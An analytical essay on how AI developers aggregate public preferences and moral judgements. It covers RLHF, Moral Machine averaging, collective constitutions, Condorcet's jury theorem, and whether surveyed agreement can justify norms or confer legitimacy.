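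Developers combine people's preferences when they train chatbots, usually without holding a vote. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare responses and developers fit a scoring function to their choices. Conitzer and colleagues note that some standard versions implicitly use the Borda count, a voting rule. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys research on how combining preferences this way can go wrong.

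Group-aware consensus lets a group block a proposal, but it counts agreement without measuring how strongly people feel, so a group that mildly disliked the proposal could block it as easily as one that strongly objected. The method may also give no answer. The opposite proposal, that hospitals must always ask, would also score 0 if the 70% voted against it, and the existing law would stand.

### Averaging moral preferences

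In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), Noothigattu and colleagues proposed a way to turn 18 million Moral Machine comparisons, made by 1.3 million people, into a rule for self-driving cars. They estimated how much weight each person gave to features such as the victims' age, then averaged the weights. A car would choose the outcome that scored highest under the average weights.

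In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) analysed this rule mathematically. Their model divides the population into a majority and a minority, and everyone within a group has the same weights. If age were the only feature, and 70% wanted to spare the young while 30% wanted just as strongly to spare the old, the average would favour the young and the car would spare them every time.

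With more features, the minority wins some of the disputes, but fewer than its share of the population. Each group's weights can be drawn as an arrow, and the angle φ (phi) between the two arrows shows how much the groups disagree, from 0° for complete agreement to 180° for complete opposition. If α (alpha) is the minority's share of the population, and every direction of difference between outcomes is equally likely, then:

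minority's share of disputes won = θ ÷ φ, where tan θ = α sin φ ÷ (1 − α + α cos φ)

Here θ (theta) is the angle between the average arrow and the majority's arrow. When the two groups' arrows are 90° apart, the groups disagree about half of all dilemmas, and a minority of 30% wins 26% of the disputes. When the arrows are 150° apart, the groups disagree about five-sixths of dilemmas, and the same minority wins 13% of the disputes. The minority therefore loses influence as the disagreement grows.

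People can also exaggerate. Feffer and colleagues show that whatever weights the minority reports, the majority can report weights that bring the average back to exactly what the majority wants. If neither group can gain by changing its answers, the majority wins every dispute. Exaggerating this way requires people to know roughly how others will answer. Few survey respondents know this, though an organised campaign might find out.

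The alternatives have drawbacks too. Taking the median weight for each feature removes an individual's reason to lie, but in this model the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. Picking one person at random and using their weights would give the minority influence in proportion to its size, on average, and nobody would gain by lying. But economists have objected that this leaves too much to chance, and many people would probably refuse to settle the ethics of self-driving cars by lottery.

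### Americans write principles for a chatbot

In 2023, the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked Americans to help choose rules for a chatbot. Anthropic trains its Claude models with a constitution, a list of principles that an AI system uses to judge which of two responses is better.

A survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population on age, gender, income and geography, but not race. Participants also had to say that they had recently read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilot participants who had not done so submitted off-topic statements. This requirement probably made the sample more interested in AI than most Americans. Huang and colleagues assumed that it would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, but many people who have heard of ChatGPT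 do not read about it and discuss it.

Participants voted on statements and could add their own, submitting 1,127 in all. The Collective Intelligence Project was the only moderator. It removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and demands that a constitution could not meet, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". After these removals, 275 statements remained.

Polis identified two opinion groups, one nearly twice as large as the other. The researchers added statements in order of group-aware consensus, starting with the highest, until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's constitution. This produced a cut-off of 0.723, so a statement equally popular in both groups needed about 85% agreement. The cut-off depended on the length of Anthropic's constitution, and a longer one would have meant that statements with less consensus were included.

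There were also too few votes to support such a precise cut-off. The 38,252 votes average about 139 for each of the 275 statements, and roughly 50 of those would be from the smaller group. At 85% agreement, the margin of error for that group would be about 10 percentage points.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) criticises the process as a kind of majority rule. The criticism is only partly right, because either opinion group could block a statement. But the rule did not protect minorities that Polis had not identified as a group. If 10% of each group strongly objected to a statement and everyone else agreed with it, the statement would score 0.81 (0.9 × 0.9) and pass.

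The rule excluded a statement that AI should put the common good before individual rights, and another that it should put individual liberty before collective welfare. Leaving out both avoids taking sides, but users will still ask the chatbot questions on which individual and collective interests conflict. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model. They also gave every principle the same weight, although people probably cared more about some than others.

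About half the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities. Anthropic then trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. The models performed about equally well in language and mathematics, but the one with the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories tested.

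The researchers decided the final text when they merged the statements and reworded them as instructions. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* lists these judgement calls and notes that the company's employees curated the constitution Claude relied on.

Anthropic published a new constitution in January 2026. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) describes it as the company's vision for Claude's values and behaviour, and *Claude’s Constitution* calls it the "final authority" on that vision. People outside the company and several Claude models contributed to it. According to Anthropic's *Societal Impacts*, the company published a study in March in which nearly 81,000 Claude.ai users described how they used AI and their hopes and fears about it. That group was much larger than the one in 2023, but its members had all chosen to use the product and to take part, and they were not voting on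 principles.

### OpenAI compares public views with its rules

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares the Model Spec, the company's written rules for model behaviour, with the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Roughly a third of them lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English.

Participants ranked four possible responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts without reading the Model Spec. The prompts covered subjects where people disagree about what a chatbot should say. An AI model ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with its ranking about 80% of the time. That figure depends on how the model interpreted the rules. OpenAI notes that the model's earlier training used data on human preferences, which could have raised agreement even where the rules are vague.

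Most of the disagreement concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. A researcher and an AI model each drafted changes to close the largest gaps, focusing on preferences participants shared. OpenAI's internal reviewers made the final decisions, adopting some proposals, postponing others and rejecting the rest. Some proposals only clarified the wording of existing principles, while others would have changed the principles. OpenAI says it is less likely to adopt changes to its higher-level rules.

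A good argument for such a review is that participants judged one conversation at a time. Helping one user write a political message may seem harmless, but the same rule could let a campaign send a million tailored messages. However, OpenAI has a commercial interest in what its models are allowed to do, and it did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant.

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes data that OpenAI released in January 2026 on the reasons behind participants' rankings. Participants had rated criteria for a good response from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own. The full version keeps about 15,000 criteria, some of which conflict. On a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to avoid moral or religious commentary unless asked, and another was to include relevant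 Islamic context. A shorter version keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt and contains neither of these. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the shorter version often reflects participants' dominant views.

The full version gives more influence to individuals with strong views. Its scoring formula multiplies a criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that 16 people rate 5 therefore scores the same as one that a single person rates 10 (5 × 2 = 10 × 1). Participants did not see the criteria that others had added, so each added criterion has only its author's rating.

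The team then asked 982 people to rank new responses to 140 of the prompts. Scores from the shorter version matched the crowd's combined ranking in 76% of comparisons, but predicted an individual's preference only a little over 60% of the time. A rule that fits the combined ranking can therefore suit many individuals badly.

### One word, several meanings

All these rules assume that people who agree with the same statement want the same thing. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed 1,500 answers from the PRISM dataset, a survey in which English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries described in their own words how an AI model should always behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, appearing in 49% of answers, and most other values appeared in fewer than a quarter.

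Some participants who asked for truthfulness wanted claims with sources, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted to hear unpopular views. A chatbot answering a question about vaccines might have to choose between giving the expert consensus and giving equal space to its critics. Participants disagreed more openly about how human a chatbot should seem and how strict its safeguards should be. Many also distinguished between what it should do by default and on request, which a simple vote cannot record.

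People wrote only a few sentences about whatever came to mind, so those outside the 49% may still care about truth. Classifying the answers also required judgement. Two human coders reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.49, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

Under the public's constitution in the Anthropic exercise, the model should be as truthful as possible, but should also give balanced information "that reflects all sides of a situation". When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model explained the evidence that it was real. Many participants would probably approve of that answer, but they had voted on general statements and not on how to apply them.

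Asking people for their reasons may help. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One person preferred the longer of two replies, which might suggest that they liked detail, but their reason was that the shorter one sounded dismissive.

Bell and colleagues used an AI model to turn such reasons, along with general statements from PRISM, into a list of principles. They compared it with a list that an older method inferred only from which responses people chose. People who compared the lists clearly preferred the new one, both for themselves and for general use. But the new list also drew on people's general values, so the comparison cannot show how much the reasons contributed. People can also prefer one list to another without accepting either as a rule.

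### Different rules for different people

Some disagreements do not need a single rule. Conitzer and colleagues give the example of a group choosing a restaurant, which can split up instead of forcing a minority to eat somewhere they dislike. Similarly, if 60% of users want a chatbot to joke and 40% want it to be formal, a setting can let each user choose. OpenAI offers some personalisation and says it may define several sets of defaults. Countries could also have different rules on, for example, how a chatbot addresses older people.

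Letting people choose their own rules works only if those who choose a rule also bear its consequences. Someone who wants a chatbot to make fake sexual images of a colleague can't settle the matter by choosing a permissive setting, because the colleague suffers the harm. Passengers might choose a car that protects them however much it endangers cyclists. Loan applicants are affected by the AI system a bank uses to assess them, but they usually can't choose it. National rules don't solve this problem if people in a country with lax rules can use AI to defraud people elsewhere.

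Conitzer and colleagues add that a national government may need one system for all its citizens, and that AI systems with different goals could conflict. People would also have to agree on which matters to leave to individual choice. Someone who thinks erotic chatbots affect only their users may want a setting that each user controls, while someone who thinks these chatbots change how users treat other people may want a common rule.

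## Whether agreement gives a reason to adopt a norm

Suppose a survey finds that 70% of adults want a common rule for erotic chatbots, and its sample, questions and aggregation method are all sound. A government that adopts the rule because of this finding still has to explain why that support is a reason to adopt it.

David Hume described the general problem in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Writers on morality, he observed, move without comment from statements about what is the case to statements about what ought to be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, most twentieth-century readers took Hume to mean that no moral conclusion follows from purely factual premises. Others think he meant only that reason needs help from feelings of approval and disapproval to discover right and wrong. On the usual reading, the government also needs a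 moral premise, such as that there should be a common rule wherever most adults want one. Asking people whether they accept that premise would not help, because their answers would be another fact about opinion. Which premise a survey needs depends on the survey's purpose.

| Purpose of the survey | Added premise |
|---|---|
| To show that a norm is right | What is right depends on what people accept |
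| To find the right answer to a hard question | Many judges are likely to be right |
| To make a rule legitimate | People are entitled to a say in rules that bind them |
| To find a rule that will work | People follow rules more readily if they accept them |
| To test or improve an ethical theory | Considered judgements are data for ethics |

### Whether acceptance makes a norm right

Some norms depend on what people accept. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, point out that AI systems need to follow social norms, such as not talking too loudly in public, as well as moral ones. If nearly everyone in a country thinks a chatbot should address older people formally, doing so is polite there, and a good survey could establish that.

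This is much harder to believe about moral norms. If acceptance made a norm right, slavery would have been right for as long as most people accepted it, and its early opponents would have been mistaken. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, note that views about the subordination of women and the superiority of white people were once almost universal. The premise also leaves open whose acceptance counts. If 60% of a country accepts facial recognition at protests but 80% of an ethnic minority rejects it, the practice would be right for the country and wrong for the minority.

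A more plausible version appeals to what people would approve of under suitable conditions. On one interpretation of Hume, calling a character trait good means that an observer who set aside their own interests would approve of it. Survey answers would then be relevant only if respondents had also set aside their own interests, which a loan applicant judging a bank's lending rule may not have done. On this version, people's actual opinions are evidence of what is right but do not make it right. *Justice After Identity* (2026) takes a similar view of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values. It treats preferences as relevant evidence but not as the final standard, because they can be prejudiced, uninformed or self-defeating.

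### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785, the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet gave an argument for trusting majorities. Suppose three people judge whether a bank's AI system is unfair, and that this question has a correct answer. Each has a 60% chance of being right, independently of the others. All three are right 21.6% of the time (0.6³), and exactly two are right 43.2% of the time (3 × 0.6² × 0.4). The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time, more often than any one of them.

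For an odd number of voters, n, who each have a probability p of being right, the general formula is:

P(majority is right) = Σ [n! ÷ (k! × (n − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

The sum runs over every number of correct votes, k, from (n + 1)/2 to n. Condorcet's theorem assumes that p is the same for everyone and above one half, and that the votes are independent. Under these conditions, the majority's chance of being right rises with the number of voters and approaches certainty.

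| Each voter's chance of being right | Majority of 101 | Majority of 1,001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 42% | 26% |
| 0.51 | 58% | 74% |
| 0.55 | 84% | 99.9% |
| 0.60 | 98% | almost 100% |

If each of 1,001 voters has a 49% chance of being right, the majority has about a 26% chance of being right. Raising each voter's chance to 51% raises the majority's to about 74%. When people are slightly more likely to be wrong than right, asking more of them makes the majority less likely to be right. Researchers would therefore need to know whether people are more likely to be right than wrong, and most ethical questions have no independent test that would show this.

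The independence condition usually fails too. People who answer a survey in private do not influence one another, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that their answers can still be correlated through common causes, such as shared evidence or a shared way of thinking. Suppose everyone has learned about AI lending from the same news reports, which have a 60% chance of being sound and a 40% chance of being misleading. Each person has a 70% chance of being right if the reports are sound, but only 30% if they are misleading, which averages 54% (0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 30%). If 1,001 people with that average were independent, their majority would be right 99.4% of the time. Because they rely on the same reports, their majority is almost always right when the reports are sound and wrong when they are misleading, so it is right only 60% of the time, and would be even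 with a million respondents.

Shared prejudice stops people's mistakes from cancelling out. If most people distrust benefit claimants, their mistakes about how an AI system should treat claimants will point in the same direction. Sampling people with different experiences and sources of information reduces this problem. Discussion makes people's judgements less independent, but it may also make each person more likely to be right. According to the encyclopedia, discussion can be expected to help in most cases, although a group can also follow a bad leader or spread misleading evidence.

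The theorem also assumes that a correct answer exists before anyone votes. Steingrüber and Baum see a tension here, since many people turn to voting because they doubt that moral questions have such answers. They add that experts could use the theorem too. In the table, a majority of 101 people who are each right 60% of the time does better than a majority of 1,001 who are each right 51% of the time. This comparison favours experts only if someone can identify people who are better at ethics. The philosopher David Estlund argues that nobody can do so beyond reasonable doubt, so those left out could fairly object to being ruled by the rest.

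Finally, the theorem applies only to votes that express a judgement about the correct answer. A car owner who says that cars should protect their passengers may be judging what is right or just saying what they want.

### Being asked and having power

People may be entitled to a say even if their answers are no better than anyone else's. Steingrüber and Baum explain why this idea is attractive. Reasonable people disagree about ethics, so a company cannot simply prove that its rules for an AI system are correct. If the people affected choose the rules, their participation might give the rules a political justification when a theoretical one is missing.

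People have the strongest claim to a say in a rule when it restricts them and they cannot avoid it. Steingrüber and Baum give the example of an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat. Someone who can easily use another assistant, or go to the shop, is no more coerced than a customer of a vegan supermarket. But if shops took orders only through that assistant, its developer would be imposing a rule on their customers. Borrowers who cannot choose which AI system assesses them therefore have a better claim to a say than users who can switch chatbots. Keeping several differently designed systems available would reduce the coercion without a vote.

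Steingrüber and Baum also see two problems with relying on participation. Any democratic procedure already contains norms that some people may reject, such as giving everyone an equal vote. Rules that everyone can agree on may be too weak to regulate anything, while stronger rules would again impose some people's values on others. They suggest combining expert judgement with public participation, and preventing any one AI system from becoming unavoidable.

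Asking people for their opinion does not by itself give them power over a decision. Suppose a bank surveys its loan applicants and then does whatever it likes. The applicants did not choose the questions, cannot block the decision and cannot remove the people who made it. Consultation gives them some power only if the bank must follow the result, or at least justify departing from it to someone who can overrule the bank.

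"Legitimacy" can mean that people recognise someone's power as justified, or that it really is justified. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) uses the word in the first sense and treats legitimacy as separate from alignment. Its example is social media, where people still questioned why a few firms should control what everyone sees and says, even though the services were useful. A survey can measure this kind of legitimacy, and consulting people may increase it. But people may accept a company's power because its advertising has misled them, so their acceptance does not show that the power is justified.

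Popularity is neither necessary nor sufficient for legitimacy in the other sense. Savulescu and colleagues point out that an unpopular law can be legitimate in a democracy if the public took part in making it, for example by electing the legislature. But if a company imposed a rule that 80% of people liked, those people would have no way to change it if they stopped liking it.

An accountable procedure is a better source of legitimacy than a survey alone, though a survey can be part of one. The best argument that a survey confers legitimacy by itself is that random selection gives everyone an equal chance of being heard, including immigrants who cannot vote. But a sample of 1,000 leaves out almost everyone, and its members do not answer to anyone for the result. Parliament might instead require a regulator to survey borrowers, publish the results and explain any decision that goes against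 them, with a right of appeal to a court. The regulator's authority would come from parliament, and the survey would make it harder for the regulator to ignore borrowers.

Whether agreement gives a reason to adopt a norm matters for AI companies that train their systems on people's judgements. According to a summary by their research group, MINT (*Paper in AI & Society (2025)*), Schuster and Kilov argue that crowdsourcing moral judgements, reinforcement learning from human feedback and written constitutions neither provide enough evidence that controversial AI outputs are right nor make them politically legitimate. Steingrüber and Baum reply that these are mainly techniques for building norms into a system, and that either experts or the public could choose the norms. Their reply defends the techniques but doesn't show that a company's choice of norms is legitimate. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale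 say that AI companies exercise "private, unaccountable sovereignty" when they define truth and appropriate behaviour for a global audience. They call for regulatory oversight as well as more participation.

*Position* (2026) points out that a legitimate procedure can produce a bad norm, and that majorities have endorsed discriminatory norms in the past. A reason to respect the result of a fair vote is therefore not a reason to think the result is right.

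### Whether people will follow the rule

A more practical argument for surveys is that rules work better if people accept them. Gustavsson and Lindblom (2023), in *Justification of principles for healthcare priority setting*, use the philosopher John Rawls's idea of stability, a principle's ability to generate its own voluntary support over time. If people reject the principles a public health service uses to choose whom to treat, they may become less willing to pay taxes for it or work in it.

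People may approve of a rule, however, without being willing to live with it. Savulescu and colleagues cite an earlier study by the Moral Machine team in which 76% of participants preferred self-driving cars to save the most lives in a crash. But on a scale from 1 to 100, their willingness to buy was 50 for a car that protected them and their families and 19 for one that would sacrifice them. They were also less likely to buy a self-driving car if the government required it to be programmed to save the most lives.

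Suppose self-driving cars would prevent 1,000 deaths a year, and a rule that sacrifices passengers to save more people would prevent another 10. If the rule cut the number of cars by 20%, the remaining cars would prevent only 808 deaths (0.8 × 1,010). Researchers who asked only which rule is more ethical would miss this. Savulescu and colleagues compare the problem to carbon emissions, where everyone gains if everyone makes a sacrifice but each person would prefer to leave it to others. They do not conclude that buyers should decide, and they suggest that governments could use incentives or compulsion.

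People's acceptance of a rule is a reason to adopt it only if the rule has a worthwhile aim, since people have willingly obeyed racist laws. The people whose acceptance matters are those who have to follow the rule, and they may be engineers or bank managers rather than the general public.

### Considered judgements as data

Philosophers test ethical theories partly by comparing them with judgements about particular cases. If a theory implied that a bank could refuse people loans because they have red hair, most philosophers would reject the theory. In reflective equilibrium, a method Rawls developed from the 1950s, a person starts with considered judgements, which they hold firmly, with the relevant information, and not just out of prejudice or self-interest. The person then looks for principles that explain these judgements, and revises one or the other when they conflict. The aim is a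 set of views that support one another.

Philosophers have traditionally used their own judgements. Savulescu and colleagues propose using the public's instead, in a procedure they call collective reflective equilibrium in practice. Researchers first remove survey answers that seem to result from misunderstandings, passing moods or the wording of a question. Policymakers, ethicists, other experts and members of the public then compare the remaining preferences with several ethical theories. They give a preference more weight if more theories support it, and dismiss one that most reasonable theories reject, however popular it is.

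Savulescu and colleagues use three theories to apply the procedure to the Moral Machine. A strict version of Kantian ethics forbids trading some people's lives for others'. Utilitarianism favours whatever produces the most well-being. Contractualism favours the rule people would choose if they did not know who they would be in the accident.

| Public preference | Strict Kantian ethics | Utilitarianism | Contractualism |
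|---|---|---|---|
| Save more people | Rejects | Supports | Supports |
| Save the young | Rejects | Supports | Probably supports if the age gap is large |
| Save women | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |

They conclude that there is a strong case for policy to reflect the preference for saving more people, but no case for it to reflect the preference for saving women. Whether policy should reflect preferences about age needs more discussion, and Germany's rules for automated driving already forbid using age to decide whom to save.

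Their screening of the data is less convincing than the comparison with theories. The Moral Machine's size and the similar preferences of its demographic groups reassure them, but everyone in those groups had chosen to take part. They also find little sign of framing effects, because written and pictorial dilemmas gave similar results. But the preference for the young may fail the procedure's own test, since most people in Bigman and Gray's study chose equal treatment when that was an option.

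One objection is that the conclusion depends on the ethical theories rather than the survey. Policymakers ignore a public preference if every theory rejects it, and if every theory supports it, they could have reached the same conclusion without a survey. Savulescu and colleagues admit that they have no ready recipe for cases where the theories disagree. Whoever chooses the theories may then largely determine the result. *The Vagueness of Integrating the Empirical and the Normative*, a study of researchers who combine data with ethics, warns that describing the method as going back and forth between the two can hide this influence, because someone has to decide how much weight moral intuitions deserve.

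Savulescu and colleagues reply that ethical theories also rest on intuitions, usually those of a few philosophers whose lives may be unusual. They argue that ignoring the public would replace the tyranny of the majority with "the tyranny of the unusual few". Public judgements can also count against a theory. Strict egalitarians would toss a coin to decide whether to save one person or five, but in a survey the researchers cite, 107 of 109 people chose to save the five. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* (Savulescu 2025) treats the agreement of two theories with the public as a reason to prefer saving the greater number.

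The reply only partly succeeds. The procedure uses surveys to choose between theories in a particular case but does not aim to revise the theories, as ordinary reflective equilibrium does. Savulescu later wrote that it is unclear how to decide which should give way when a theory and an intuition conflict. Gustavsson and Lindblom give the public's judgements a larger role by treating them and moral theory as inputs to the same process, which can change either.

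Survey answers can be evidence against a moral theory, as in an argument by the philosophers Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve that draws on surveys about health. In one case, a patient is equally likely to develop a mild or a very severe impairment and can take a drug against only one of them. Respondents were indifferent between the drugs. In another case, half of a group will develop the mild impairment and half the severe one, and only one half can be treated. Respondents now preferred to help those who would be worse off. Otsuka and Voorhoeve used this difference to argue against the theory that it is enough to give extra weight to anyone who is badly off. They concluded that inequality between people matters in itself.

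The philosopher Richard Brandt raised another worry, that making judgements consistent may only rearrange people's prejudices. *Experimental philosophical bioethics and normative inference* (Earp, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) suggests using experiments to find unreliable judgements first. In one such experiment, people watched the same video of a child having a finger pricked, and thought the child was in more pain when told the child was called Samuel rather than Samantha. This is a reason to distrust a judgement that boys and girls with the same injury need different pain treatment. Researchers could test survey answers about AI in the same way, for example by changing only the name of a loan applicant. They would still have to assume that the name is morally irrelevant, so experiments reduce the role of moral assumptions but don't remove it.

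### Why valid law does not depend on polls

A law is valid if a body with the authority to make it has followed the required procedure. Earp and colleagues mention bans on assisted dying that existed even though large majorities wanted to permit it. A poll did not entitle courts to ignore those bans. A proposal to make companies prove that their AI systems are safe does not become law just because 76% of adults support it. Legislators may treat the poll as a reason to vote for the proposal, but the proposal becomes law through their vote.

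Rights protect people even when a majority would vote against them. Savulescu and colleagues report that, in their research on whom to save in an emergency, people always favoured non-disabled people over disabled people, even when the disability was mild. A hospital AI system trained on these answers would give disabled patients lower priority. Yet the European Convention on Human Rights protects the right to life without discrimination, and Savulescu writes that in many countries it is probably unlawful to deny children with Down syndrome an equal chance of a heart transplant because of their expected quality of life. A larger survey would not weaken the children's claim, because the right is meant to protect them from such preferences.

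Rights still leave public opinion some role in law. Elected governments agreed to the Convention, and legislatures can amend constitutions, usually by a more demanding procedure than ordinary laws require. People also disagree about what a right requires, and a survey may show how they understand it. But the decision belongs to a court, which must give legal reasons, or to a legislature, which must answer to voters.

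### Legal tests that refer to expectations or consensus

Some legal tests refer to what people expect. After a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, in May 2019, police used a geofence warrant to identify a suspect, Okello Chatrie. Such a warrant makes a technology company provide data on the phones that were in an area at a particular time. In June 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled six to three that obtaining Chatrie's location data from Google was a search, because people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in records of their phone's location. The Court left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was reasonable, according to Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026).

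The justices disagreed about what privacy people can expect. At the hearing, Chief Justice John Roberts asked why people should expect privacy for data they voluntarily share with companies (Washington Examiner, *John Roberts questions ‘expectation of privacy’ for voluntarily shared location data*, 2026). Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, answered that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), an argument based on how people normally use phones rather than on an opinion poll.

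A survey could check some of the facts behind such an argument, such as how many users know that their phone records their location, but it could not settle what is reasonable. Suppose 80% of users think the police can easily get their location data, but 85% think the police should need a warrant. Most users would then seem not to expect privacy, but to think they are entitled to it. If what is reasonable depended only on what people predict, a government could remove the protection by announcing that it tracks everyone. EU product liability law makes a similar distinction by referring to the safety that people are entitled to expect, which may be more than they actually expect.

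Courts can also measure consensus by looking at legislation. In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the US Supreme Court prohibited the execution of people with intellectual disabilities, relying mainly on a trend in state laws as evidence of a national consensus. It mentioned opinion polls only as further support, and Chief Justice William Rehnquist objected even to that in his dissent, partly because the polls' methods were unclear.

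Surveys can be useful when jurors apply a concept that ordinary people understand differently from the law. Earp and colleagues describe experiments by the legal scholar Roseanna Sommers in which many people thought that someone could give valid consent after being deceived, although several areas of law treat such consent as invalid. A court might explain the legal meaning to jurors, and legislators might reconsider the definition. The same gap could matter if a company misled people to get their consent to train AI on their data. A survey would show that the legal and ordinary definitions differ, but not which one the law should use.

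### What each premise requires of a survey

The right sample and questions depend on which premise the researchers use. Researchers need a random sample to estimate how many people accept a rule. A random sample is less important for finding a judgement that conflicts with an ethical theory, and a few people with unusual experiences may be more useful for that purpose. A short question may be enough to find out whether drivers would buy a car, but not whether they have thought carefully about whom it should save.

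| Premise | Sample | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| What is right depends on what people accept | A probability sample of the community whose acceptance counts | Ask whether people accept the norm for everyone, not just whether it suits them |
| Many judges are likely to be right | Informed people with varied experiences and sources, even if they do not mirror the population | Ask what is right, not what people want, and record what information they relied on |
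| People are entitled to a say | Everyone the rule binds, with enough people from small groups to report their answers separately | Describe the real decision, let people propose other options and say what power their answers have |
| People follow rules more readily if they accept them | The people who must follow or pay for the rule | Ask what they would do under the rule, and compare their answers with behaviour where possible |
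| Considered judgements are data for ethics | People in different social positions, including those the rule could harm | Give information and time, vary the cases and wording at random, and ask for reasons |
| A legal test refers to public expectations | People in the situation the test describes, such as phone users | Ask separately what people predict and what they think they are entitled to |
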